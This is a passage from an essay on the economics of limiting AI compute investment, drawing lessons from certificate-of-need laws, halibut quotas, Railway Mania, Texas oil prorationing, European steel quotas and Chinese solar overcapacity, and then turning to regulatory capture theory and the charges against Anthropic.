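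Salkever and Bice (1976), in *The Impact of Certificate-of-Need Controls on Hospital Investment*, made one of the earliest estimates of the laws' effects. Hospitals in states with the laws added beds more slowly but spent more on new services and equipment, and their total investment was no lower. In a later book, Salkever and Bice estimated that the laws reduced growth in beds by 5% to 9%. They suggested that spending shifted because the agencies concentrated on beds and because hospitals that couldn't add beds still had the money and the internal pressure to expand.

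The coverage of the laws fits this account. In 1979 they subjected about 90% of spending on new construction to review, but only 25% of spending on equipment, so a hospital could avoid most of the scrutiny by buying machines instead of building.

Potetz was not convinced by Salkever and Bice's finding that hospitals bought more equipment under the laws. Their data covered 1968 to 1972, when few states had programmes and all of those were new. Hospital projects take years to complete, and many laws exempted those already under way. In Massachusetts, almost none of the capital spending in the first two years after the law passed was subject to review. If hospitals bought more equipment in those years, the law can hardly have been the only cause. Potetz thought there were strong theoretical reasons to expect hospitals to substitute equipment for beds, but that this evidence could probably be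 discounted. In her reading, the newer studies found no clear effect on total investment, and most found none on beds either.

Agencies approved about 93% of applications. That alone does not show that they were lenient, because a hospital that expected a refusal might not have applied, or might have asked for more than it wanted and accepted a cut.

Later research has supported part of the 1976 result. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) finds that most studies show fewer hospital beds in states with the laws, although results are less clear in studies that follow states before and after a change in the law. One of the better of these found no increase in beds when states repealed their laws. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, but the conclusions are not especially favorable to hospitals.

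After half a century of research, it is still unclear whether certificate-of-need laws reduced US hospital spending. Estimates in *Certificate of need laws*, a 2020 review by Conover and Bailey, range from a 20.6% increase to a 1.8% decrease. Courtemanche and Garuccio doubt the method behind the highest estimate, and they find credible studies showing effects in both directions.

There is better evidence that investment shifted to places and equipment the laws did not cover. Surgery centres perform profitable operations without keeping patients overnight. Stratmann and colleagues (2024), in a study that Courtemanche and Garuccio consider particularly rigorous, found over 40% more of these centres per person after six states stopped requiring certificates for them. Where a state that required certificates for MRI machines bordered one that did not, the border counties on the unregulated side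 had 6.4 more machines per million people. Some hospitals on the regulated side rented mobile scanners, which the law did not cover, and stopped once they could legally buy their own.

The laws didn't obviously enrich the hospitals they protected, either. Existing hospitals could often oppose a competitor's application, and Kentucky refused 57% of opposed applications between 2019 and 2023, compared with 16% of unopposed ones that went through a full review, though opponents may have chosen the weakest applications. But the laws also kept existing hospitals from expanding, and hospitals could not freely raise their prices. Courtemanche and Garuccio calculate that hospitals' operating margins in 2024 averaged 5.1% in states with the laws and 5.9% elsewhere.

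A change in how hospitals were paid did the most to weaken the arms race. From 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for the elderly, paid hospitals a flat amount for each diagnosis instead of covering their costs. Private insurers also began to bargain harder. Hospitals now had to pay for more of any unnecessary machine themselves. Most studies of the earlier period found that competition between hospitals raised costs, while studies of the later period find that it lowers them. Congress dropped the federal requirement for certificates in 1986.

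### When does the money stop moving?

| Law | What it limited | What competitors could still buy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette broadcast ban | Television and radio commercials | Print advertising, billboards, promotions | Spending fell 30% in a year, then recovered |
| Halibut licences in British Columbia | Number of boats | Gear, hooks and crew | Season shrank from 65 days to six |
| Halibut quotas in Alaska | Each holder's share of the catch | Any boat or gear, and other people's quota | Number of boats fell 47% by 2010 |
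| Certificates of need | Mainly beds and buildings | Much equipment, and sites across the border | Probably fewer beds, no clear fall in total spending |

Of these laws, only halibut quotas produced a lasting cut in spending, and they did not restrict equipment. They fixed how much each owner could catch, so spending more no longer brought in more fish. The other laws let competitors keep trying to gain at each other's expense and blocked only one way of doing it, so the savings depended on how well the remaining ways worked. Adding hooks to a halibut boat was a very good substitute for buying a second boat. Magazine advertisements were a poor substitute for television, at least at first, which is probably why the companies did not move the whole $217 million at once.

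A limit on the size of training runs looks like the ban on cigarette advertising. It would block the most conspicuous use of compute but leave companies free to spend on experiments, data and better training methods. Cigarette companies took about four years to bring their spending back to its old level. A cut that short would do little for someone who fears overinvestment, but it might satisfy someone who, like Amodei, wants time for safety research. AI companies would probably adapt faster, because they already spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

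The comparison with cigarettes fails because research makes an AI model more useful to its buyers, while advertising does not improve a cigarette. Cigarette companies could all have stopped advertising on air and sold as much as before. If AI companies all stopped research, they would keep their market shares, but the market would grow more slowly.

Tradable compute permits are economically closer to boat licences than to fishing quotas. A fishing quota fixes the holder's share of the catch, whereas a compute permit, like a boat licence, limits only one of the inputs the holder uses to compete. A company that trains better models with the same chips would still take its rivals' customers, so companies would keep competing on salaries, data and training methods. A ceiling on all compute would still reduce capital expenditure, but it would do less to relieve the competitive pressure on each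 company.

A true equivalent of halibut quotas would guarantee each AI company a fixed share of the industry's revenue. The companies would then have little reason to race, but also little reason to improve their products or lower their prices. Halibut quotas mostly avoid this problem because halibut are much the same whoever catches them, and because biologists can estimate how many the fleet may take each year. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how much AI the world should buy. In a weaker version, companies would share the rewards of success. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this also makes them less willing to take risks.

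Certificates of need most resemble building permits for data centres. They covered nearly all new hospital buildings but only a quarter of the equipment. A data-centre permit likewise covers the building, while most of the money goes into the chips. A company that is refused a new site can put newer chips into an old one, much as a hospital that was refused new beds could buy a scanner. Providers could also avoid a state's rules by putting MRI machines across the border, as companies can with data centres.

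Potetz points out that local hospital reviewers had little reason to refuse a project, because local patients benefited from the new wing while insurers and taxpayers over a much wider area paid for it. A data centre's neighbours get the noise and perhaps higher electricity bills, while most of its users live elsewhere. Local officials are therefore more likely to refuse a data centre than they were to refuse a hospital.

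## What happened when governments limited capacity in overbuilt industries?

Railway companies, oil producers, steelmakers and solar manufacturers have all built far more than their customers would pay for. In each case a government tried to limit construction or output. In Britain, every railway needed Parliament's approval before construction, so Parliament could have prevented the overbuilding. The authorities in Texas, Europe and China mostly intervened after prices had collapsed.

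### Parliament and the Railway Mania

A British railway company in the 1840s needed an act of Parliament before it could lay track, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Private investors provided all the money. In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and Parliament authorised 91 more. It authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a history of what became known as the Railway Mania.

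Construction followed a year or two later. Spending on it came to 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848, according to estimates quoted in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015). The four largest AI spenders plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, a little over 2% of American GDP.

The British government anticipated the railway boom. In 1844 William Gladstone, who ran the Board of Trade, persuaded Parliament to consider tighter regulation of railways, and for about a year a department of the board under Lord Dalhousie screened every proposal. The department wanted Parliament to ration schemes so that they would form an integrated national network. The prime minister, Robert Peel, told Parliament he doubted whether it should let so much capital flow into one kind of enterprise. The department lost its screening role in July 1845, just before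 railway promotion peaked.

The approval figures in *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) suggest that its removal was not the reason the boom got out of hand.

| Session | Did the department advise? | Schemes considered | Acts passed | Share passed | Miles authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | Yes | 249 | 121 | 49% | 2,700 |
| 1846 | No | 558 | 272 | 49% | 4,538 |

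Parliament rejected half of the schemes in both years. It was stricter than American hospital regulators, who approved about 93% of applications, but it did not cap the total. When promoters submitted more than twice as many schemes, the number Parliament passed also more than doubled.

Historians disagree about how much influence the department had while it lasted. Campbell and Turner report that Parliament ignored 35.5% of its recommendations, which would mean that it lacked authority. Odlyzko, relying on the reports of the parliamentary committees, finds that Parliament's departures from the recommendations were mostly few and small. On his account, the department had authority and still recommended thousands of miles of new track.

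### Why did the screening fail?

The department could only judge schemes that promoters brought to it, not plan a network of its own, and it had no railway engineers on its staff. *The Times* thought the department could not properly examine even a quarter of the proposals. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Monteagle told the House of Lords in February 1845 that the department could not have considered the merits of every scheme if press reports of how long it spent on each were true.

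Many members of Parliament also had money in railways, as did many of the constituents whose votes they needed. Parliament therefore sent each group of competing schemes to a committee of five members who had no personal or local interest in them. Members got around the rule by trading votes. A newspaper explained in 1847 that a member for Yorkshire might judge a Cornish railway while a member for Cornwall judged one in Yorkshire, and the two could make a deal.

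Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, estimated how often members traded votes. They mapped which members had an interest in which companies, then compared members who could trade votes with those who could not. Investors and routes were fixed before anyone knew who would sit on which committee, so members could not have chosen their interests with a trade in mind. Vote trading accounted for nearly a quarter of the approved bills. The companies that benefited were worth less on the stock market than others, and the practice cost investors between a third of one percent and one percent of GDP.

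Even honest and well-staffed regulators might have approved the wrong lines, because they shared the promoters' beliefs about demand. Nearly everyone thought railways would earn most of their money by carrying people between big cities. The Manchester and Leeds Railway told Parliament to expect an average journey of 31.1 miles, but in early 1843 the actual average was 14.4 miles. Peel was enthusiastic about "direct lines", which ran as straight as possible between cities and missed the towns in between. By the early 1850s most people in the industry regarded these lines as expensive mistakes.

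The economic historian Mark Casson argues that a stronger government department could have prevented much of the waste. He designed a rail network of 13,000 miles that would have served Britain in 1914 as well as the 20,000 miles it actually had. Odlyzko accepts the design but argues that planners in 1845 could not have foreseen the traffic of 1914 and would probably have built even more direct lines. Part of his evidence is a meeting of engineers in 1852, where John Hawkshaw said that government planning would have produced "rigid unbending straight lines" and nobody is recorded as disagreeing. This is weak evidence of what a government would have done. The journey forecasts are better evidence for his view, since Parliament examined them year after year without noticing that they were about double what they should have been.

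### Did the railways build because their rivals did?

Campbell and Turner compare the expansion to a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same logic as the spending contest described earlier. The established companies might have done best if nobody had expanded, but once others were expanding, each had good reason to do the same.

Across the country, the share of established railway companies' lines that faced no alternative route fell from 72% in 1843 to 32% by 1850. In 1843, for example, the London and South Western Railway had the only line between London and Southampton, a journey of 80 miles. By 1850 a passenger could take the rival Great Western to Basingstoke and join the South Western there, for a total of 88.25 miles. The Great Western needed only a short extension to take most of that passenger's fare.

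The companies most exposed to new competitors expanded the most. Larger companies also earned higher returns on their capital in 1850, which suggests that staying small would not have protected a company. That result comes from 17 companies, and the large ones may have done better for some other reason. Still, the findings are unusually direct evidence for the theory behind a rule that binds every company, because they show companies expanding to defend themselves while expansion was making the industry poorer.

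Parliament made railway overbuilding worse by approving schemes one at a time. Each newly approved line threatened an existing company, which then applied for a line of its own. Refusing all competing lines would have ended that cycle, but it would also have protected the existing companies' monopolies. Average fares fell for every class of passenger between 1843 and 1850.

A lack of money eventually limited railway expansion, which the screening had failed to do. Construction cost about 50% more than the companies had projected, and revenue was 30% to 40% below their projections. Railway dividends fell from 7% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850, and Odlyzko's index of share prices dropped 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. In 1850 Parliament authorised eight miles of new railway. The approvals of the 1840s would have brought the network to almost 12,000 miles, and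 companies had built about 60% of that total by 1852.

It is less certain that investors were irrational. Odlyzko calls the episode a collective hallucination, because investors had enough information by mid-1846 to know that the industry as a whole could not earn what they expected. Campbell, in separate work, finds that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices about as well as those of other companies, and concludes that there was no bubble. The track also proved useful. In 1849 an analyst dismissed as visionary a forecast in *The Times* that railway traffic would nearly double by 1875, but railway revenue had doubled by 1857.

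### Texas sends soldiers to the oil field

In October 1930 a prospector struck oil in East Texas, in the largest field yet found. It was 43 miles long and at its peak supplied 37% of American oil and 22% of the world's, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*. The Depression was already reducing demand. The price fell from $1.10 a barrel to 10 cents, according to *Railroad Commission Milestones*, and reached a low of two cents in August 1931. Producing a barrel cost about 80 cents.

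Producers kept pumping at those prices because of a legal doctrine called the rule of capture, under which oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Because oil flows underground, an owner who waited for a better price would lose it to the neighbours. Thousands of small operators drilled wells so close together that the derricks nearly touched. The rush also reduced the natural pressure that pushes oil to the surface, which threatened to leave much of it in the ground for good.

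Large companies and many landowners wanted quotas. Most small operators suspected that the large companies wanted to ruin them, so they opposed quotas. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency that at first regulated railways and later oil as well, had the power to set quotas. It had one engineer, no geologists and poorly paid inspectors, some of whom took bribes.

In April 1931 the commission limited the field to 90,000 barrels a day, rising later to 130,000. Opponents blocked the order in court. In July the commission tried again with a limit of 250,000 barrels. Donoghue (1932), in *Economics*, wrote that it apparently did so on the theory that any plan was better than none. A federal court then ruled that the commission could limit output only to prevent physical waste, such as damage to the field, and not to support the price. By August the field was producing over a million barrels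 a day.

On 14 August some 1,200 producers met in Tyler and voted unanimously to ask Governor Ross Sterling for martial law. Three days later he declared a state of insurrection and ordered 1,100 National Guard soldiers to the oil field, and by noon the next day every well had stopped, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. Small operators had some reason to doubt that the soldiers were neutral. Sterling had once been president of Humble, one of the large companies that favoured limits, and the general in command, Jacob Wolters, was a lawyer for another, the Texas Company.

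The field reopened on 5 September with a quota of 400,000 barrels a day, according to Stephen F. Austin State University's *The general restored order in East Texas field*. The price jumped to 85 cents almost overnight. A million barrels at two cents had brought in $20,000 a day, while 400,000 barrels at 85 cents brought in $340,000, or 17 times as much. This increase explains why people who had fought the quotas in court came to ask for soldiers.

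The higher price also made cheating much more profitable. Operators secretly pumped "hot oil" and smuggled it across state lines. The quota's design added to the problem. *The Oil Wars* notes that it allowed each well 225 barrels a day regardless of how much land or oil the owner had, so an owner could earn a larger share of the total by drilling more wells. If 9,300 wells had to share 400,000 barrels equally, each would get only 43. Halibut boat owners had similarly responded to limits by spending money on whatever the rule did not restrict.

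A federal judge ended martial law in February 1932, and the US Supreme Court later agreed that it had been illegal. In November the Texas legislature let the commission set output according to market demand. But the commission no longer had soldiers to police those 9,300 wells, and operators could intimidate its inspectors. Hot oil kept flowing, and prices fell again, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

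Texas lacked a way to keep hot oil out of the market. Congress banned interstate shipments of it in 1933. *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935* recounts that the Supreme Court struck down the ban in January 1935 and that Congress passed a replacement, the Connally Hot Oil Act, within seven weeks. Inspectors could now concentrate on pipelines, railways and refineries, which were far fewer than wells and harder to hide. The combination of state quotas and a federal ban on shipments lasted for decades.

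Texas's limits on oil production stopped ruinous overproduction in 1931, but by the early 1960s they were keeping thousands of unnecessary wells in business. The state exempted its least productive wells from most cuts, since closing them would have ruined small owners, so the cuts fell on the best wells. Regulated wells were allowed to run for only about eight days a month. The economist M. A. Adelman estimated in *Efficiency of Resource Use in Crude Petroleum* (1964) that this waste cost a little over $2 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the value of all the crude oil produced in the United States.

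### European steel and the manifest crisis

Steelmakers in the European Community had expanded for a boom that ended in 1974. Their output fell from 156 million tonnes to 125 million the following year, and for the next decade they used around 60% to 70% of their capacity. Much of the industry belonged to governments or depended on them, and few ministers wanted to close a mill in a town with no other large employer.

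The European Commission first tried voluntary limits, agreeing delivery targets from 1977 with the steelmakers, who formed an association called Eurofer to negotiate them. The arrangement broke down in 1980, when demand fell again and companies cut prices to keep their mills running. In October that year the Commission declared a "manifest crisis", which under the treaty on coal and steel allowed it to impose compulsory quotas with governments' approval. The West German government, whose steelmakers were among the most efficient, agreed reluctantly.

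The Commission gave each company a quarterly limit for each main type of steel, based on its past output. The standard fine was 75 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for each tonne over quota. Companies cheated anyway. The best-known offender was Klöckner, a German steelmaker that had recently built a modern mill in Bremen and complained that a quota based on earlier years left the mill half idle. It overproduced for several quarters, received heavy fines and lost a series of cases in the European Court of Justice. Small, low-cost Italian producers around Brescia also undermined the system.

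Klöckner's complaint points to a weakness in any quota based on past output. Such a quota rewards the owner of an old mill for keeping it open and penalises a company that has just built a better one. The quotas held up prices but gave owners no reason to close mills.

The closures came from a second rule, a code adopted in 1981 that let governments subsidise a steelmaker only if it reduced its capacity. Most such aid had to end by the close of 1985. In 1983 the Commission told each country how much to cut. By 1986 the industry had closed about 30 million tonnes of rolling capacity, nearly a fifth of what it had in 1980. Employment fell from almost 800,000 in 1974 to around 400,000 in the late 1980s, though much of that loss came before the quotas. Governments spent roughly 40 billion ecus on aid. The quotas ended in June 1988, after demand had recovered.

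It is hard to say how much of this the rules achieved. British Steel shed tens of thousands of workers because its government insisted, and American and British steelmakers closed mills in the same years without any quota to protect them. The European system did spread the closures across countries, so that no government had to close its mills while its neighbours kept theirs. This took eight years and a great deal of public money.

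### China's campaign against involution

China's solar industry is the most recent case, and the one in which companies and officials have disagreed most openly about who may organise capacity cuts. By 2024 Chinese factories could make about twice as many solar panels a year as the world installed. They could also make more than three million tonnes of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar cells, which was also about twice the demand. Local governments had encouraged the expansion with cheap land, loans and power. The price of polysilicon fell from around 300 yuan a kilogram in 2022 to about 35 in mid-2025, which was below most producers' costs. Reuters calculated that five of the largest solar companies cut about 87,000 jobs in 2024, nearly a third of their staff.

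Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning that everyone works harder without getting ahead. The Communist Party's leadership first warned against it in July 2024. That December more than 30 solar companies promised to limit their output under quotas arranged by their trade association. Prices kept falling for another six months. In July 2025 a commission chaired by President Xi Jinping called for ending disorderly price competition and closing outdated capacity in an orderly way.

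Polysilicon producers then proposed to buy out their weaker competitors. Reuters reported that they planned to raise about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to acquire and shut at least a million tonnes of capacity, nearly a third of the total. By September the price had passed 50 yuan, although hardly any plants had closed. Traders were reacting to the prospect of government support and to producers holding back output. In December the companies registered a joint firm to make the purchases, with capital of 3 billion yuan instead of the roughly 50 billion they had discussed.

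In January 2026 China's antitrust authority summoned the main polysilicon producers and their trade association. It told them not to agree on prices, output, capacity or rates of production, and not to divide the market according to each company's stake in the joint firm. This ruled out most of what the buyout plan was meant to do. Another part of the government had demanded an end to excessive competition, but the companies were now barred from ending it by agreement. American AI companies face much the same difficulty in agreeing to a joint pause.

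China has since relied more on rules that companies do not have to negotiate with each other. It abolished its export tax rebate for solar products from April 2026, which raised costs for every exporter at once. In September 2025, officials had proposed stricter limits on the electricity used to make polysilicon. They estimated that the limits would reduce usable capacity to about 2.4 million tonnes a year as older plants failed to comply. That would still exceed demand by about 900,000 tonnes a year if demand stays near its 2024 level of roughly 1.5 million tonnes.

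### Does AI computing meet the same conditions?

Except for the railways, the limits came late. They also applied to products that were much the same whoever made them, when prices had fallen so far that the producers themselves wanted help.

| | When the limits began | Product | Market at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Before construction | Routes, each different | Rising share prices and dividends |
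| Texas oil | Six months after the discovery | Crude oil | Price below cost |
| European steel | Six years after demand peaked | Mostly standard grades | Falling prices, idle mills |
| Chinese solar | After capacity reached twice demand | Polysilicon and panels | Price below most producers' costs |
| AI computing, late 2026 | No general limit yet | Chip time is fairly standard, models are not | Shortage of capacity |

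AI computing resembles the railways of the 1840s more than it resembles oil, steel or solar. Demand exceeds supply, investors are still willing to pay, and companies order capacity partly because their competitors do. Prices do not yet show any overbuilding. A regulator who wanted to limit capacity now would have to rely on a forecast of demand, as Dalhousie's department did. In 1845, promoters overestimated what the lines would earn at first, and almost everyone underestimated how much traffic would grow later.

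A quota is much easier to write when everyone can measure the product. Barrels of oil and tonnes of steel are good measures of how much a company adds to a glut. Chip hours would also work if a government were worried about idle data centres and bad debts, but they are a poorer measure of a model's capability because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation.

Falling prices led some opponents of limits to support them. Texas operators who had sued to stop the quotas asked for martial law four months later. If the price of computing collapsed, AI companies and their lenders might ask for limits on capacity just as urgently. Those limits would be designed to protect revenue, and the companies would want them lifted as soon as demand recovered, whether or not AI had become any safer. So far, AI company leaders have asked for limits on capability while still short of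 chips, so they are less likely to be trying to escape a glut.

Enforcement would be easier for AI than it was for oil, at least within one country. The Texas commission had to watch thousands of wells, while only a handful of companies run frontier training. The Connally Act worked by controlling the few routes to market, and AI depends on an even smaller number of factories that make advanced chips. But Europe's experience with steel suggests that having few companies to monitor doesn't ensure compliance. The European Commission knew every large steelmaker, and Klöckner still ignored its quota because the profit on a modern mill was worth the risk of a fine.

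Excess computing capacity should also disappear faster than excess oil wells or steel mills. Wells and mills can run for decades, so governments had to either pay people to close them or protect them indefinitely. AI chips become outdated within several years. If companies stopped buying new ones, much of the surplus would lose its value without any buyout, although the buildings and power connections would remain.

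Texas, Europe and China acted too late to prevent waste. The money had already been spent, and they could at most decide who would bear the loss. Acting late is not a serious fault if a government's aim is to prevent dangerous AI, because a data centre can't train a model while it is switched off. The soldiers in East Texas shut down the largest oil field in the world in a day, long after its owners had drilled the wells. A government could in principle do the same to finished data centres, but their owners would still owe the money they had borrowed to build them, and would press for permission to restart.

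## Who gained when companies asked to be regulated?

The oil producers, steelmakers and solar companies in the previous section mostly turned to governments after prices collapsed. American electricity companies, railroads and airlines sought or welcomed regulation for longer-term reasons, and economists have since tried to measure who gained. Their results matter here because critics accuse AI executives who ask for rules of trying to keep out competitors. That would be regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it regulates.

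### Why would a company want a regulator?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would rather have barriers against competitors than money, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. He used this to explain why American oil refiners had import quotas, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, instead of $2.5 billion in cash, which would have been worth as much to the refiners.

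Some of his evidence came from state weight limits on trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railroads in the early 1930s. States set lower limits where railroads depended more on short hauls. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered capture the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. One weakness was that it didn't explain why regulators sometimes help customers too. The economist Sam Peltzman explained this in 1976. A politician needs support from an industry's customers as well as its owners, so he won't give the owners everything. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and a monopoly earns the most by charging $16, selling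 6 million units for a profit of $36 million. If a regulator cuts the price to $15, sales rise to 7 million and profit falls only to $35 million, while existing customers save $6 million. Because a small cut from the monopoly price costs the owners little and pleases customers, a regulator who wants support will set the price below the monopoly level.

Peltzman later added that useful safety rules can still favour large companies. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), his examples include drug trials, which established firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, whose costs drove many small banks out of business.

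Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might get rid of costly rules. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983), using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because they make more money when their legal competitors have to close. Neither group has to deceive the other, and the Baptists' concern about alcohol is real whether or not anyone profits from the laws.

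### Electricity companies offer a bargain

American cities in the 1880s and 1890s often let several electricity companies serve the same streets. In June 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago Edison and led the industry's trade association, proposed giving each company an exclusive territory and, in return, having a public body set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. His main reason, quoted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898’s Historic Speech*, was that "acute competition necessarily frightens the investor" and makes capital expensive. He said a company protected from competitors could borrow more cheaply and charge less. Giberson's *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities* describes the proposal as controversial at the time.

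More than two dozen states created such commissions between 1907 and 1914. Jarrell (1978), in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, found that the states that acted first had lower prices, the opposite of what we would expect if the purpose had been to protect customers from monopolies. According to Geddes (1992), in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, prices in the early states were 45% lower before regulation than in the states that waited, and profits were 30% lower. After regulation, prices in the early states rose by 25% and profits by 40%. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, say prices there fell more slowly than in other states, so the 25% rise is probably relative to what prices would have been without regulation.

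Higher prices don't prove capture, however. City officials had demanded bribes and sometimes held prices too low for a company to recover the cost of its power stations. Companies may have needed higher prices and a more reliable regulator before they would build. If so, investment should have risen under the state commissions.

Lyon and Wilson tested this with census data for 1902 to 1937 and found that investment fell under state regulation. Without state regulation, private generating capacity grew by an average of about 117% every five years. In one of their models, a state commission reduced that growth by 51 percentage points. By 1937 the average regulated state would have had 75% more capacity without its commission. The effect was concentrated in fast-growing states, reaching 195% in California but only 2% in New Hampshire. It was not statistically significant in their simplest model.

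The electricity companies therefore seem to have gained from regulation, as Stigler would have expected, and their investment slowed as a result. A company without competitors can charge more, sell less and build fewer power stations. A few protected AI companies might buy fewer chips for the same reason. Anyone worried about the pace of AI might welcome that, but customers would pay higher prices, and the companies would not necessarily cut the most dangerous research.

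### Railroads and the law of 1887

American railroads in the 1880s repeatedly agreed to share traffic and keep up their rates, but members kept breaking the agreements by offering secret discounts. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned this traffic sharing, called pooling, required railroads to publish their rates, and created a federal commission to enforce the rules. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that many railroad executives had wanted federal regulation because they could not control competition among themselves. Most people had previously seen the law as a victory for farmers and merchants over the railroads. The ban on pooling seems to count against Kolko's argument, but published rates made secret discounts easier to detect.

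Share prices support part of Kolko's claim. Prager (1989) found in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* that the act significantly raised the value of railroad shares. The shares fell when courts severely restricted the commission's powers in the 1890s. Investors evidently thought the commission was good for railroads, but this doesn't show who had asked for it.

Some customers gained too. A railroad might have charged $10 to carry a ton of freight between two big cities, where it had competitors, and $12 to carry it only to a small town on the way, where it had none. The act restricted such pricing. The railroad could comply by lowering the $12 or raising the $10, and raising the $10 was less risky when its competitors had to make the same choice. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* concludes from share prices that the rule benefited both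 railroads and short-distance shippers. That left long-distance shippers paying more. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, in *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, add that the commission's early rulings reduced the railroads' gains. These findings fit Peltzman's account better than Stigler's.

All of this evidence comes from event studies, the method that gave conflicting results for the cigarette advertising ban. *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder, 1985) examined 20 major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that such studies were surprisingly poor at detecting any effect, because investors had usually anticipated the official announcements. A study that finds no gain is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The railroad studies did find gains, so this problem affects them less, but the size of those gains remains doubtful.

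### Airlines compete with empty seats

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Stigler noted that by 1971 it had not admitted any new major carrier, and it admitted none before Congress began to dismantle the system in 1978.

The board had no authority over flights that stayed within one state, so the legal scholar Michael Levine could compare fares inside and outside its control. In 1965 he pointed out that the lowest fare between Los Angeles and San Francisco was about $11, while a passenger flying a similar distance from Boston to Washington, under the board's rules, paid about $25. Defenders of the board replied that California had better weather and heavy traffic. Those advantages might explain some of the gap, but the Boston to Washington route was busy too.

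The airlines did not keep most of the extra money. Suppose a flight costs $5,000 to operate and the official fare is $100. A plane with 80 passengers makes a profit of $3,000. Airlines cannot cut fares to win more passengers, but they can offer more departures, and business travellers tend to choose the airline with the most convenient flight. Airlines will therefore keep adding flights until the average plane carries 50 people and the profit is gone. In the early 1970s, American airlines flew with roughly half their seats empty. They also competed on meals and lounges, and American Airlines put a piano bar in its 747s.

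In 1971 the board let American, TWA and United agree to reduce flights on several transcontinental routes. After three decades of protection from new competitors, the airlines still needed a separate limit on capacity to stop them from overspending. A law that licensed only a few AI companies could likewise fail to restrain spending, because each company would still want to beat the others and research takes a lot of chips.

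### How can a limit on profit raise spending?

Regulation can also directly reward a company for buying equipment. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed this in 1962 for companies whose regulators limit profit to a fixed percentage of capital, as American electricity regulators traditionally did.

A hypothetical monopoly has $1,000 million of equipment and earns $150 million a year after operating costs. That is a return of 15%, and its investors require 7%. A regulator then limits the return to 10%. The company could lower its prices until it earned only $100 million. Or it could keep its prices, buy another $500 million of equipment it barely needs, and report the same $150 million as a 10% return on $1,500 million.

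| All figures in $ million | Equipment | Yearly earnings | Required by investors | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 150 | 70 | 80 |
| Limit of 10%, lower prices | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Limit of 10%, extra equipment | 1,500 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| Limit of 12%, extra equipment | 1,250 | 150 | 87.5 | 62.5 |

The unnecessary equipment leaves the owners $15 million a year better off than lower prices would. The example ignores wear and tear and assumes that the regulator counts all the equipment.

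A higher limit reduces the waste, as the bottom row shows, because the company has less profit to disguise. This helps reconcile the Averch–Johnson effect with the fall in investment that Lyon and Wilson found. Generous regulators let a company behave more like an ordinary monopoly, which restricts its sales and builds less.

The effect also disappears if the company earns no more than investors require. In the 1970s and 1980s, American regulators resisted price rises and refused to let utilities recover the cost of some new power stations. By 1981 the average return on utilities' equity was almost four percentage points below the interest rate on their new debt, according to Geddes. Utilities then became reluctant to build even where customers needed more power.

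None of the AI proposals described so far would fix a company's return on capital. If Congress treated frontier AI as a public utility, with a permitted return of 10% and the same 7% cost of capital, every extra $10 billion of chips would bring a company's owners $300 million a year. The company would also have less reason to pay engineers to find ways of using fewer chips, since salaries would earn no return. Utility regulation would therefore tend to raise the spending a government wanted to restrain.

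### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025. He said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that it was to blame for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Anthropic's Jack Clark called the criticism perplexing, and The Decoder linked the dispute to the company's support for California's SB 53. Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, defended it as "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025).

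Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and made it more specific after Amodei's November essay. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that tests and audits are fixed costs that a big lab with one family of models can absorb, but that they don't suit the many small custom models that businesses use.

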